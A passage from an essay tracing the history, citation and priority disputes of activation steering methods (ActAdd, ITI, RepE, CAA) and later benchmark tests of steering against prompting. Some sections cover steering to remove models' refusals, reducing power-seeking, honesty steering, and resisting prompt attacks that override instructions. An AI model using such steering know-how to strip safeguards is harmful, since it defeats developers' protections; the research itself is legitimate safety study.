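Zou and colleagues also tried to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The May group had used one pair of sentences, but Zou and colleagues used a set that the model had written about the tower, and replaced "Paris" with "Rome" in each. In their example, the steered model placed the tower in Rome and still correctly placed the Louvre in Paris. They give individual answers but no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the example was chosen because it worked, which is also true of the examples in the post.

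Their experiment on memorised text is more convincing. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters completed 89.3 per cent of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a reading vector derived from the contrast between famous and invented quotations reduced this to 47.6 per cent, and subtracting one derived from the openings of famous books reduced it to 37.9 per cent. When the team shuffled the numbers within the vectors, which keeps their size but destroys their direction, the rate stayed at 85 per cent or more. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 per cent, so the vectors reduced recitation with little effect on general knowledge.

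"Representation Engineering" also used LoRRA to make models behave less immorally and seek less power in a set of text games. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the immorality score fell from 96.6 to 92.4 and the power score from 105.4 to 99.9, while the game reward rose slightly. These results are closer to the May group's hope of changing a model's goals than anything in their post, but the changes are small.

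### How Zou and colleagues cite the group

Zou and colleagues cite the group more fully than the Harvard team does. They refer to "a series of blog posts" that culminated in ActAdd, and describe the method as using differences between activations on individual examples to capture a concept. Their reference list has five entries for the group: three posts about the maze network, the May post and the August preprint. It credits all four posts to the Alignment Forum. In the TruthfulQA test, they cite only the preprint.

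After this passage, which also covers ITI and a study of Othello-GPT, the RepE paper describes its work as "building on this line of work". This gives some support to the ActAdd paper's later statement that RepE followed it, but the phrase credits several groups at once and doesn't show which ideas came from which group.

Hendrycks, the last of the paper's 21 authors, had taken part in the argument in the comments. He had asked the May group in 2023 for a fuller conceptual comparison with the closest earlier work or, preferably, experiments. He and his colleagues provided an experiment for activation addition within five months. But their paper does not cite the work on task vectors by Ilharco and colleagues, which he had searched for in the post and found in a footnote. It also does not cite the papers by Subramani and colleagues and by Dathathri and colleagues. Omitting task vectors is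 the hardest to defend because LoRRA, like task vectors, steers a model by changing its weights.

### The three methods compared

Late in the same year, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a related method, in-context vectors, to replace the worked examples in a prompt. They run the model on the examples in advance, extract a direction from the activations, and add it to later runs, so the examples no longer take up space in the prompt. As in RepE, the direction summarises several examples, while activation addition can work with just one pair.

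None of these papers compared activation addition, ITI and RepE directly. The TruthfulQA scores for ITI and RepE are not a substitute, because Li and colleagues mainly judged written answers and Zou and colleagues used multiple choice. On multiple choice, ITI gained 4.1 points with Alpaca and 5.6 with Vicuna, far less than contrast vectors gained with Llama 2. However, the models differ, and contrast vectors need much more computation for each answer. The table describes the methods as their developers presented them in 2023.

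| | ActAdd | ITI | RepE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Two short prompts, and trials to choose a layer and coefficient | Labelled true and false answers to about 40 questions or more | Usually 5 to 128 examples for a reading vector; two instructions for a contrast vector; general instruction data for LoRRA |
| Place of intervention | Residual stream before one layer, usually at the front of the prompt | Outputs of selected attention heads, at every new token | Activations in one or more layers; attention weights in LoRRA |
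| Way of finding the direction | Difference between two runs, position by position | Probes select the heads; the difference between averages gave the best direction | PCA on many differences, or a new difference for each question; LoRRA trains weights to match such differences |
| Evaluation | Topic, sentiment and style of text from GPT-2-XL; perplexity; recall of everyday facts | Written and multiple-choice answers on TruthfulQA; two other question sets | Multiple choice on TruthfulQA; tests of utility, morality, power-seeking, factual edits and memorised text |

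## How later papers cite the posts and judge the method

By 2025, researchers writing about steering routinely credited Turner and his colleagues but seldom cited the May post. Some also tested steering more strictly than anyone had in 2023, and it often did poorly.

### Whom four recent papers credit

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current citation practice. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for comparing methods. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) tests contrastive steering, and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new method. The table shows which works each paper cites when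 it introduces steering and its history.

| Paper | Kind | May 2023 post | ActAdd paper | CAA | ITI | RepE | Subramani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and colleagues | Survey | No | Yes, dated 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Benchmark | No | Yes, dated 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hao and colleagues | Evaluation | No | Yes, dated 2024 | Yes | No | No | No |
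| Feng and colleagues | New method | Unclear | Unclear, dated 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear citations | | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues cite "Turner et al., 2023", which could refer to either the post or the first preprint, so the totals exclude that citation. A "No" means only that the team does not mention the work in its introductory account, and a long survey may well discuss it later. The four papers were chosen for their relevance to the method and can't represent the field, in which Wehner and colleagues count over 100 new papers in a single year.

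Later papers differ in how they credit Turner and his colleagues. Wehner and colleagues call Turner's paper and ITI the "initial work" on activation steering. Hao and colleagues credit Turner and his colleagues with introducing activation engineering, and describe CAA as an extension. Wu and colleagues begin the history of steering in language models with Subramani's optimised vectors. Feng and colleagues cite RepE, ITI and CAA in their first sentence, cite Turner in a longer list two sentences later, and call only ITI "pioneering".

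Wu and colleagues cite four Alignment Forum posts, including two by Turner's team on the maze network, so reluctance to cite forums does not explain why they omit the May post. For the work on GPT-2-XL they cite the paper, a natural choice once a paper exists.

### A method from 2023 with a date of 2024

The group retitled its paper in October 2024, so anyone who copies the current arXiv reference gets the new title and may also take the new date. Hao and colleagues write that contrastive steering emerged in 2023, but the work they cite for this is dated October 2024 in their reference list. They date CAA to July 2024, also from a revised version, which makes it appear three months older than ActAdd, the method it extends. Readers who know how arXiv numbers papers can still get the correct month, August 2023, from the identifier in the ActAdd entry, which stays the same across versions.

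In a historical appendix, Wu and colleagues follow the maze posts with a group of methods that safety researchers took up "from late 2023", including ITI, RepE and the ActAdd paper. That date is too late for ITI, which appeared in June, and for activation addition, which appeared in May. They also list ITI as 2024, because they cite its conference proceedings. Late dating is therefore not limited to forum research, but only the May post would have established the earlier date for activation addition.

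### How CAA and RepE attract the credit

None of the four teams credits CAA or RepE alone, but a reader could easily think they do, partly because CAA is the version that researchers now test. It has a short formula, a reviewed paper and a single vector that can be added at every token. Hao and colleagues chose it as the most minimal form of contrastive steering, and their formula for one pair of prompts is CAA with a one-pair dataset. That formula makes activation addition look like a special case of its successor and omits the separate vector that the May group used for each position.

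In their survey, Wehner and colleagues call the whole field representation engineering because the term also covers changes to weights, and they mention activation engineering and activation steering as alternatives. RepE shares that name, so Zou and colleagues can look like the founders of the field, even though the survey puts Turner and ITI first.

"Activation addition" has become an ordinary technical term. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, use it for adding any scaled direction to an activation, wherever the direction came from. Wu and colleagues describe their steering step as "simple activation addition". They credit Marks and Tegmark (October 2023) with the mean-difference vector they add, but in their historical appendix they trace the technique in image models back to Larsen.

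### Steering against prompting

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to test whether steering methods work. They took 500 concepts from lists describing the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands. Each feature has a vector that researchers can use for steering. For each concept, they collected 72 texts that contained it and 72 that did not, and gave the same examples to every method that needed training data.

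They then steered the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters while the models answered ten unrelated requests per concept. Half of the requests served to choose the strength of steering and the other half to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

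score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an excellent answer that never mentions the concept scores 0, as does gibberish that mentions it. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, and the team placed this instruction before the request.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Averaged over both models, the results were:

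| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Finetuning, three kinds | – | 0.615–0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LAT, the reading method from RepE | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector optimised through the model | 0.912 | 0.026 |

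In AxBench, the mean-difference vector detected concepts as well as any other method, but its steering score was about a quarter of prompting's. The gap was wider on the larger model, where prompting rose from about 0.7 to 1.07 while the mean difference stayed between 0.16 and 0.32. This is the clearest evidence against steering as a general replacement for prompts, though the task suits prompts well because asking a model to mention something is easy. AxBench does not test traits such as honesty, which a model may fail to show even when asked. Many of the SAE descriptions also concern particular words rather than broader ideas.

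In AxBench, the mean difference steered better than a trained probe, as it had for Li and colleagues and for Zou and colleagues. The vector optimised through the whole model, the method most similar to Subramani's, scored lowest of the steering methods. But ReFT-r1 also relies on optimisation and scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, so AxBench does not show that avoiding optimisation is an advantage. LAT's low score is weak evidence against RepE, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random, whereas Zou and colleagues had paired honest and dishonest instructions. No method in the benchmark used a single contrast pair, so AxBench did not test activation addition in its original form.

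Wehner and colleagues reviewed the published literature and reached the opposite conclusion, that representation engineering tends to control behaviour better than prompting, finetuning or methods that act on the choice of tokens. Many of the comparisons they pooled probably come from papers that introduce a steering method. In such papers, the method's developers choose the task and have more reason to tune their own method than the prompt. AxBench tunes each steering method separately and evaluates them all on the same test, so it deserves more weight on this point. Wehner and colleagues themselves call for better benchmarks.

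Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, added that steering saves less computing than its advocates suggest. A prompt's share of the memory a model uses for a context equals its share of the tokens, so a 100-token prompt takes up about 2.4 per cent of the memory for a 4,096-token context, and less for a longer one. A steering vector needs far less memory, but someone has to store it and build it into the software. Wu judged that the newer steering methods of mid-2025 were promising but still behind prompting on AxBench.

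### Reliability from one input to the next

The CAA paper mostly reported averages, which can hide failures. If a vector raises a score by 0.5 on 70 per cent of inputs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average still rises by 0.2.

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) examined CAA's effect on individual inputs, using Anthropic's model-written questions. A vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and for some behaviours it tended to be the opposite of what they intended. Other behaviours were hard to steer at every layer and strength they tried. Part of the apparent success came from irrelevant features of the questions. However, vectors that worked tended to keep working when they changed the surrounding prompt. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar pattern for seven ways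 of writing the prompts. All seven steered in the right direction on average and none was clearly best, but individual samples often moved the wrong way.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether results for three methods carry over between models. One method was DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of different layers. The other two use activation vectors to make a model perform a task. One of these vectors is called a task vector, but it is unrelated to the weight differences that Ilharco and colleagues call by the same name. The study covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, where the original studies had used a handful. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. These results give reason to doubt steering results from only one or two models, but the study did not test activation addition or CAA.

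### Contrast pairs outside their own dataset

Hao and colleagues come closest to a modern test of the May post's approach. In a 2025 ICLR workshop paper, they steered Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using two kinds of vectors. They computed CAA vectors by averaging over Anthropic's multiple-choice questions. They computed each "ActAdd" vector from the last-token activations for one pair of plain descriptions, such as "Strategize to maximize control over decision-making processes" and an instruction to defer to humans.

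On further questions from Anthropic's set, CAA worked at moderate strengths, up to about +2 on the smaller model and +6 on the larger one, but the answers broke down at higher strengths. ActAdd failed on the smaller model and moved the larger one somewhat in the right direction. This comparison favours CAA because only its vectors came from questions in the same format as the test.

The team then had DeepSeek R1 write 540 questions like those users ask, and Llama 3 70B rated the steered answers for the target behaviour and for coherence. Neither kind of vector had a clear effect. As the strength increased, ActAdd damaged coherence faster than CAA did. Hao and colleagues concluded that steering is reliable only on the kind of text the vector came from. Tan and colleagues had been more optimistic, but they had altered prompts within one dataset, a much smaller change than moving to new questions.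 Hao and colleagues did not check the model's ratings against human ones, so they may have missed small effects.

They also measured how the number of contrast pairs affects scores on the exam questions of MMLU, at a strength of +2:

| Pairs in the vector | Change, 8 billion | Change, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 3 | −4.8% | −17.3% |
| 8 | +3.3% | −12.4% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
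| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

A vector from one multiple-choice pair may mostly represent the answer letter, which would affect MMLU scores because MMLU also asks for a letter. A pair like "Love" and "Hate" doesn't have this problem, so the large loss from a single pair is weak evidence against activation addition. The table is better evidence for averaging over several pairs when the examples are multiple-choice questions. It also shows the larger model losing more at every size, which is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion, based on coherence ratings, that larger models withstand steering better.

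In one further test, steering at a strength of 1 made the smaller model's normal answers less probable on almost all topics. In another, the team found odd strings of words that reversed a steered answer, though users would be unlikely to type them by accident.

### Turner's experiments on Gemini

Turner later tried to steer Gemini at Google DeepMind, and he and Mark Kurzeja described the result as "largely negative". CAA had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early tests suggested that it would not carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they switched to BiDPO. BiDPO trains a vector by gradient descent so that adding it makes the right answer more likely and subtracting it makes the right answer less likely. Activation addition had differed from earlier work because it found vectors without gradient descent, and the switch to BiDPO gave that up.

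On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the trained vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by 16 percentage points. Putting the same 256 training questions into the prompt raised it by only 4 points, and LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, raised it by 17.8. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, the vector raised accuracy by 17.6 points to 92.6 per cent, but prompting reached 95 per cent and LoRA reached at least that. Steering lost its advantage over prompting because the model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt, not because the vector had become weaker.

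Another encouraging result, an apparent gain on a second truthfulness test, turned out to come from reversed answer labels. A team inside Google had preferred the steered model to a prompted one but changed its mind with the new version. Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt the quality of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which weakens both their early successes and the later comparison.

Turner wrote that Ryan Greenblatt, who had been sceptical, had predicted the outcome better than Turner himself had, and that he wanted Greenblatt to get credit for it. Turner still thought that steering had particular uses and gave clues about how models work, but he no longer expected it to improve benchmark scores generally.

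### Where steering has an advantage

In the discussion of CAA, Greenblatt accepted that activation addition sometimes needs fewer examples than ordinary finetuning to change a model's behaviour, and named the experiments by Liu and colleagues as the best evidence. He also thought it could work better than a quickly written prompt with examples, especially when the examples do not make the goal obvious. But he doubted that steering would add anything once developers had plenty of data and had trained well on it.

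The Gemini work gave mixed evidence on how many examples are needed. On the first version, one training step on one question raised the TruthfulQA score by about 10 points. On the second version, training on a single question no longer reliably raised the score, while LoRA raised it by 13 points with 16 examples.

Suppressing a behaviour may be a better use of steering. A user can try to override an instruction in a model's prompt, but can't delete a vector that the developer adds inside the network. *On representation steering* describes RePS, a trained method that withstood prompt-based attacks which defeated an instruction not to mention something. This security advantage doesn't depend on steering being more accurate than a prompt under normal conditions.

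Laboratories also steer models to find out what their internal features do. In 2024, Anthropic researchers, including Monte MacDiarmid of the May group, studied SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet and steered by holding a feature at a chosen value. If the output changes in a way that matches the feature's description, that is evidence for the description, and steering doesn't need to outperform a prompt for this purpose. Steering also has some practical uses. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which SAE features kept a model from writing regular expressions in its code with the best available trade-off, and Hao and colleagues point to a commercial steering tool from the company Goodfire. These projects depend on trained SAEs, so they support steering in general more than subtracting one prompt from another.

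### Newer ways of applying the vector

Several recent methods keep the contrast between examples and change how they apply the result. Vu and Nguyen start from the problem of choosing a coefficient. Modern models rescale each activation before using it, so its direction matters more than its length. If an activation of length |*h*| is at right angles to the steering direction, adding that direction with strength α turns it by an angle θ, where

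tan θ = α / |*h*|

If an activation has a length of 40, steering with a strength of 40 turns it by 45 degrees, and a strength of 400 turns it by 84 degrees. Activations grow from layer to layer, and at a length of 80, a strength of 40 turns them by only 27 degrees. Vu and Nguyen therefore set the angle directly. They take the direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, much as CAA would. They report smooth control over refusal, with little loss on general benchmarks, in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

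Another approach is to steer less often. The forum post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* describes changing a token's activation only when a simple classifier classifies it as dishonest. This recovered honesty with a fraction of the capability loss caused by adding the same vector everywhere.

Feng and colleagues change fewer activations. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 70.5 per cent unsteered, 71.6 with ITI and 73.7 with a newer method. Changing one of the 128 activations in a single attention head gave 74.5. But they had tried 32 of those activations, and the best of 32 will look good partly by luck. Their full method avoids this by selecting activations that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, in the good example of each contrast pair. They report that it outperforms competing methods on several tasks while changing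 at most 100 activations.

The least flattering recent figures for the simple mean difference come from Bao (2026), in *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering*, who compared it with trained methods at making models refuse requests and at stopping them from refusing. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Model | Method | Causing refusal | Suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Mean difference | 99 | 16 |
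| | CDAS, Bao's trained method | 100 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | Mean difference | 83 | 6 |
| | CDAS | 100 | 84 |

The mean difference could add the behaviour but barely remove it, and it was worse at both on the larger model. Rimsky had found a similar asymmetry with sycophancy in 2023.

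## Who was first, by which standard

A reader who goes by the dates in recent reference lists would put ITI before activation addition, and might put CAA before it too. The table below shows when each work became public, when it reached arXiv, and when a refereed venue published it.

| Work | First public appearance | First arXiv version | First reviewed publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | May 2022 | May 2022 | ACL (Findings), May 2022 |
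| Task vectors | December 2022 | December 2022 | ICLR, May 2023 |
| Maze posts | March 2023 | October 2023 | None known |
| GPT-2-XL post | 13 May 2023 | 20 August 2023, as the ActAdd paper | None known |
| ITI | 6 June 2023 | 6 June 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 |
| ActAdd paper | 20 August 2023 | 20 August 2023 | None known |
| RepE | October 2023 | October 2023 | None known |
| CAA | July 2023, in Rimsky's posts | December 2023 | ACL, August 2024 |

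Among the 2023 language-model methods, the GPT-2-XL post became public first, followed by ITI, CAA and RepE. The order on arXiv is ITI, ActAdd, RepE, CAA. Only ITI and CAA are known to have been published after peer review.

Who was first also depends on the achievement in question. The broad one is steering a language model by adding a reusable vector to its activations. In May 2023 the group made the narrower claim of being first to do this with vectors found without optimisation.

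### Five ways to decide

By the standard of first public statement, Subramani and colleagues were first to the broad achievement by a year. Turner's group was first to the narrow one, with a post published 24 days before the ITI paper, unless one counts the 2022 experiment in which researchers picked vectors out of GPT-2's weights by hand. Read strictly, this standard also covers untested ideas, which moves the group's date back to March, when it proposed a "niceness vector" for language models but had not yet tried it.

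If the standard is the first arXiv paper, ITI came before ActAdd. Li and colleagues uploaded the ITI paper on 6 June 2023, 75 days before the ActAdd paper appeared, although the post on which the ActAdd paper was based had come out before ITI.

This only partly weakens the narrow claim, because ITI still uses some optimisation to train the probes that choose its attention heads. In the NeurIPS proceedings abstract, Li and colleagues describe "a learned set of directions", though an arXiv version has only "a set of directions". The ActAdd paper may still be the first on arXiv to steer a language model using only the difference between two prompts, but it can't be the first to compute a steering direction from a model's own activations, since ITI's best direction was a difference between averages.

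An arXiv date also covers only what was in the paper on that date. ITI went through six versions, and the file grew by nearly a fifth in the last one, posted in June 2024. The ActAdd paper went through five, and its August 2023 date does not cover the comparisons with rival methods added later.

If only refereed work counts, Subramani and colleagues still come first overall. Among the 2023 methods, ITI, a NeurIPS spotlight, comes first and CAA second. This standard excludes activation addition but includes its successor, CAA, so it is a poor guide to who had the idea first.

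Turner and colleagues formatted an early version of their paper with the template of AAAI, another large AI conference. The template adds a 2024 AAAI copyright line, which does not mean that the conference accepted the paper.

If using the idea in any kind of model counts, nobody in the table was first. Larsen et al. and White had added attribute vectors to the latent vectors of faces by 2016, and the group's paper credits both. jsteinhardt applied roughly this standard when they called the ideas well explored. The standard is useful for tracing where the arithmetic came from, but it gives no credit for discovering that the arithmetic works in a text model not trained for it, which few people could have been confident of in advance.

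The last standard is who introduced the terms now in use, and the answer varies by term. "Steering vector" comes from Subramani and colleagues. The May post introduced "activation addition" and, by the group's own account, "activation engineering". "Representation engineering" dates from October 2023, and Wehner and colleagues use it for the whole field. They call it "a novel paradigm" in a journal survey published in September 2025, more than three years after Subramani's paper.

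A name can therefore make a practice look younger than it is. Turner and colleagues named activation engineering, but in at least one early version of their paper they describe it "as pioneered by" Subramani and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues.

### The case for arXiv dates

In the May 2023 thread, a commenter noted that Stable Diffusion users had done arithmetic on weights before Ilharco and colleagues. Hendrycks answered that the usual standard is the date when a "standard-sized paper" first appears on arXiv, so Ilharco and colleagues were first in the most standard sense. He conceded that it was "not obvious who was first in all senses" and added that conferences are stricter, because they treat a paper as prior art only once it has been published.

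His reason was that if anything less than a paper secured priority, there would be an arms race, with everyone "spamming snippets before doing careful, extensive science".

A good argument against dating activation addition from the group's March 2023 proposal is that crediting untested proposals discourages researchers from testing their ideas before they post them. Suppose one researcher posts an untested idea in March, while another has been testing the same idea since January and publishes in June. If the March post gets the credit, it goes to the person who did less work. Next time, the second researcher will post the idea in January and perhaps never finish the tests.

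The argument is weaker against the May post, which was a long report with measurements, failures and code. In *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, the group described the paper as a write-up of the GPT-2 work with "a few systematic tests" added. Some of those tests were much larger than the ones in the post, but the method and the main finding had been public since May.

ArXiv also enforces less care than the argument requires. It has no referees, so a researcher in a hurry can upload a thin paper to secure an early date. Hendrycks's condition that the paper be of standard size helps prevent this, but a long forum post can meet that condition too.

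### The case for any public text

The opposing view is that priority should record when other people could first learn of a result. European patent law applies a similar standard. Anything made available to the public in any form before the filing date counts against a claim that an invention is new. The analogy is imperfect because patent offices use the rule to refuse monopolies rather than award credit, but it shows that an institution can work with informal sources.

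If forum posts earn no credit, groups also have an incentive to delay sharing their results. A group that posts in May may lose priority to a reader who writes a paper faster, so it would be safer to keep the results private until August. The readers who ran their own experiments on the post's code would then have had to wait.

A text should at least have a reliable date and be findable by people outside the group that produced it. Otherwise, later researchers have no fair chance of citing it. A message in a private chat doesn't meet this standard, but the May post does, because the ITI and RepE teams both found and cited it.

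Applied consistently, this view puts the users of Stable Diffusion ahead of Ilharco and colleagues for arithmetic on weights, if someone can produce the users' dated posts. It also puts Rimsky's averaging over contrast pairs, public on 28 July 2023, ahead of both the ActAdd paper and RepE.

A reasonable compromise is to date a result from the day it was public, wherever it appeared, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat it. The May post meets this standard, but the March proposal doesn't because it had no result to repeat. The rule also satisfies most of what Hendrycks wanted, since a snippet would rarely give enough detail.

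### What conferences require

Conferences have rules about recent work, but the rules govern what referees may demand from authors. They don't settle who was first.

NeurIPS 2023 treated work that appeared less than two months before the deadline as concurrent, and did not expect authors to compare their methods with it. Full papers were due on 17 May, four days after the group's post. Li and colleagues therefore did not have to compare their method with the post, but they cited it anyway.

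ICLR's 2025 guidance set a four-month window for recent work, counted from publication at a refereed venue. It encouraged authors to discuss all relevant work but excused them for not knowing about papers that were only on arXiv. Turner and colleagues submitted to this conference, which had a deadline of 1 October 2024. By then, ITI had been in the NeurIPS proceedings for almost ten months, and ICLR itself had published the language model arithmetic of Dekoninck and colleagues in May, so referees could expect the submission to discuss both. They could not have insisted on RepE if the group had been unaware of it, though the group did cite it. Because activation addition has no known reviewed publication, the same rule does not firmly require ICLR authors who have never heard of it to discuss it.

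ACL's policy uses a three-month cutoff and applies to papers, refereed or not. It excuses authors for missing unpublished work, particularly if it is recent or little cited, and asks them to cite the refereed version of a paper when one exists. This last request is sensible, but it makes work look later than it was. An author who follows it will cite CAA as an August 2024 paper, although Rimsky had posted the central experiment thirteen months earlier.

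All three conferences wrote these rules with papers in mind, so a referee who wants to treat a forum post as prior work has to decide how far the rules apply to it.

### An editable post as evidence

Nobody disputes the May post's publication date, but its original contents are harder to establish because the group edited the text after publication, for instance to add the reference to Merullo and colleagues.

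The two public copies of the post also no longer match. On the Alignment Forum, a note under the Eiffel Tower example says only that the steering prompts capitalise "Eiffel Tower" and the user's prompt does not. On Turner's own site, the note says that the steered model capitalises the name, and presents this as evidence that the vector does more than inject tokens for the model to copy. A historian who quotes Turner's copy as the group's view in May 2023 may be dating that argument too early.

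Comments can also change after they are posted. Hendrycks's opening comment now includes an update about the footnote he eventually found, so the first replies may respond to a shorter version.

Several kinds of evidence can fix the wording at a given date:

- LessWrong's stored revisions preserve earlier wordings.
- The Internet Archive may hold a copy from the time, which the post's authors can't alter.
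- People quote passages in the comments, as one of the five did with the claim to be first.
- The history of the code repository shows when the group added each experiment, but programmers can set those dates themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an outside copy.

Even without the original text, it is clear that the group had steered GPT-2-XL with differences between prompts by the end of May 2023. Readers, including some of the group's critics, discussed the results and ran the method themselves, and on 25 May, twelve days before ITI reached arXiv, Kwa added to his comment about the post. The current text is almost useless, however, for judging how fairly the group treated task vectors on the first day, because Turner rewrote that part during the argument.

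ArXiv's numbered versions avoid most of this trouble. Readers can check whether the ITI paper cited the post in June 2023 by opening the 6 June version.

### Priority, independence and influence

Publication dates show which team published first, but it takes other evidence to establish whether the second team worked independently or needed the first team's work.

Whether ITI was developed independently depends on what the team knew while working, so the NeurIPS deadlines are better evidence than the arXiv date. Abstracts were due on 11 May 2023, two days before the post, and complete papers on 17 May. The four days between the post and the paper deadline were not enough to train a probe for each of LLaMA-7B's 1,024 attention heads, test the intervention and write a paper. Li and colleagues had very probably settled on their method before they could have read the post.

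This does not rule out every connection. The maze posts had been public since March, the two teams had advisers in common, and researchers share ideas in conversation and in drafts. Dated drafts, correspondence or the early history of the Harvard team's code could settle the matter. For now, the best evidence of independence comes from Turner and colleagues, who had an interest in claiming influence. They wrote in an early version of their paper that the ITI team "independently developed a similar method".

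Evidence of influence can include a borrowed procedure, reused code or an acknowledgement by the later researchers. The link from activation addition to CAA is the clearest in this history, since Turner worked on both and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* cites the ActAdd preprint. The evidence is weaker for RepE. Zou and colleagues certainly knew of activation addition, since they cited and tested it, but that does not show whether their own methods would have been different without it.

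The NeurIPS 2025 call for papers let authors treat very recent papers as contemporaneous, but any paper that had influenced a submission counted as prior work, however new it was. Under that rule, a team that read a post the week before the deadline and used its idea could not treat the post as contemporaneous.

Work can also come first without visibly influencing what follows. Neither the post nor the first ActAdd preprint cites the neuron edits that Suau and colleagues made to GPT-2 in 2020. If the group didn't know about those edits, Suau and colleagues had priority for editing a language model's activations without optimisation, and the group developed its own version of the idea independently.
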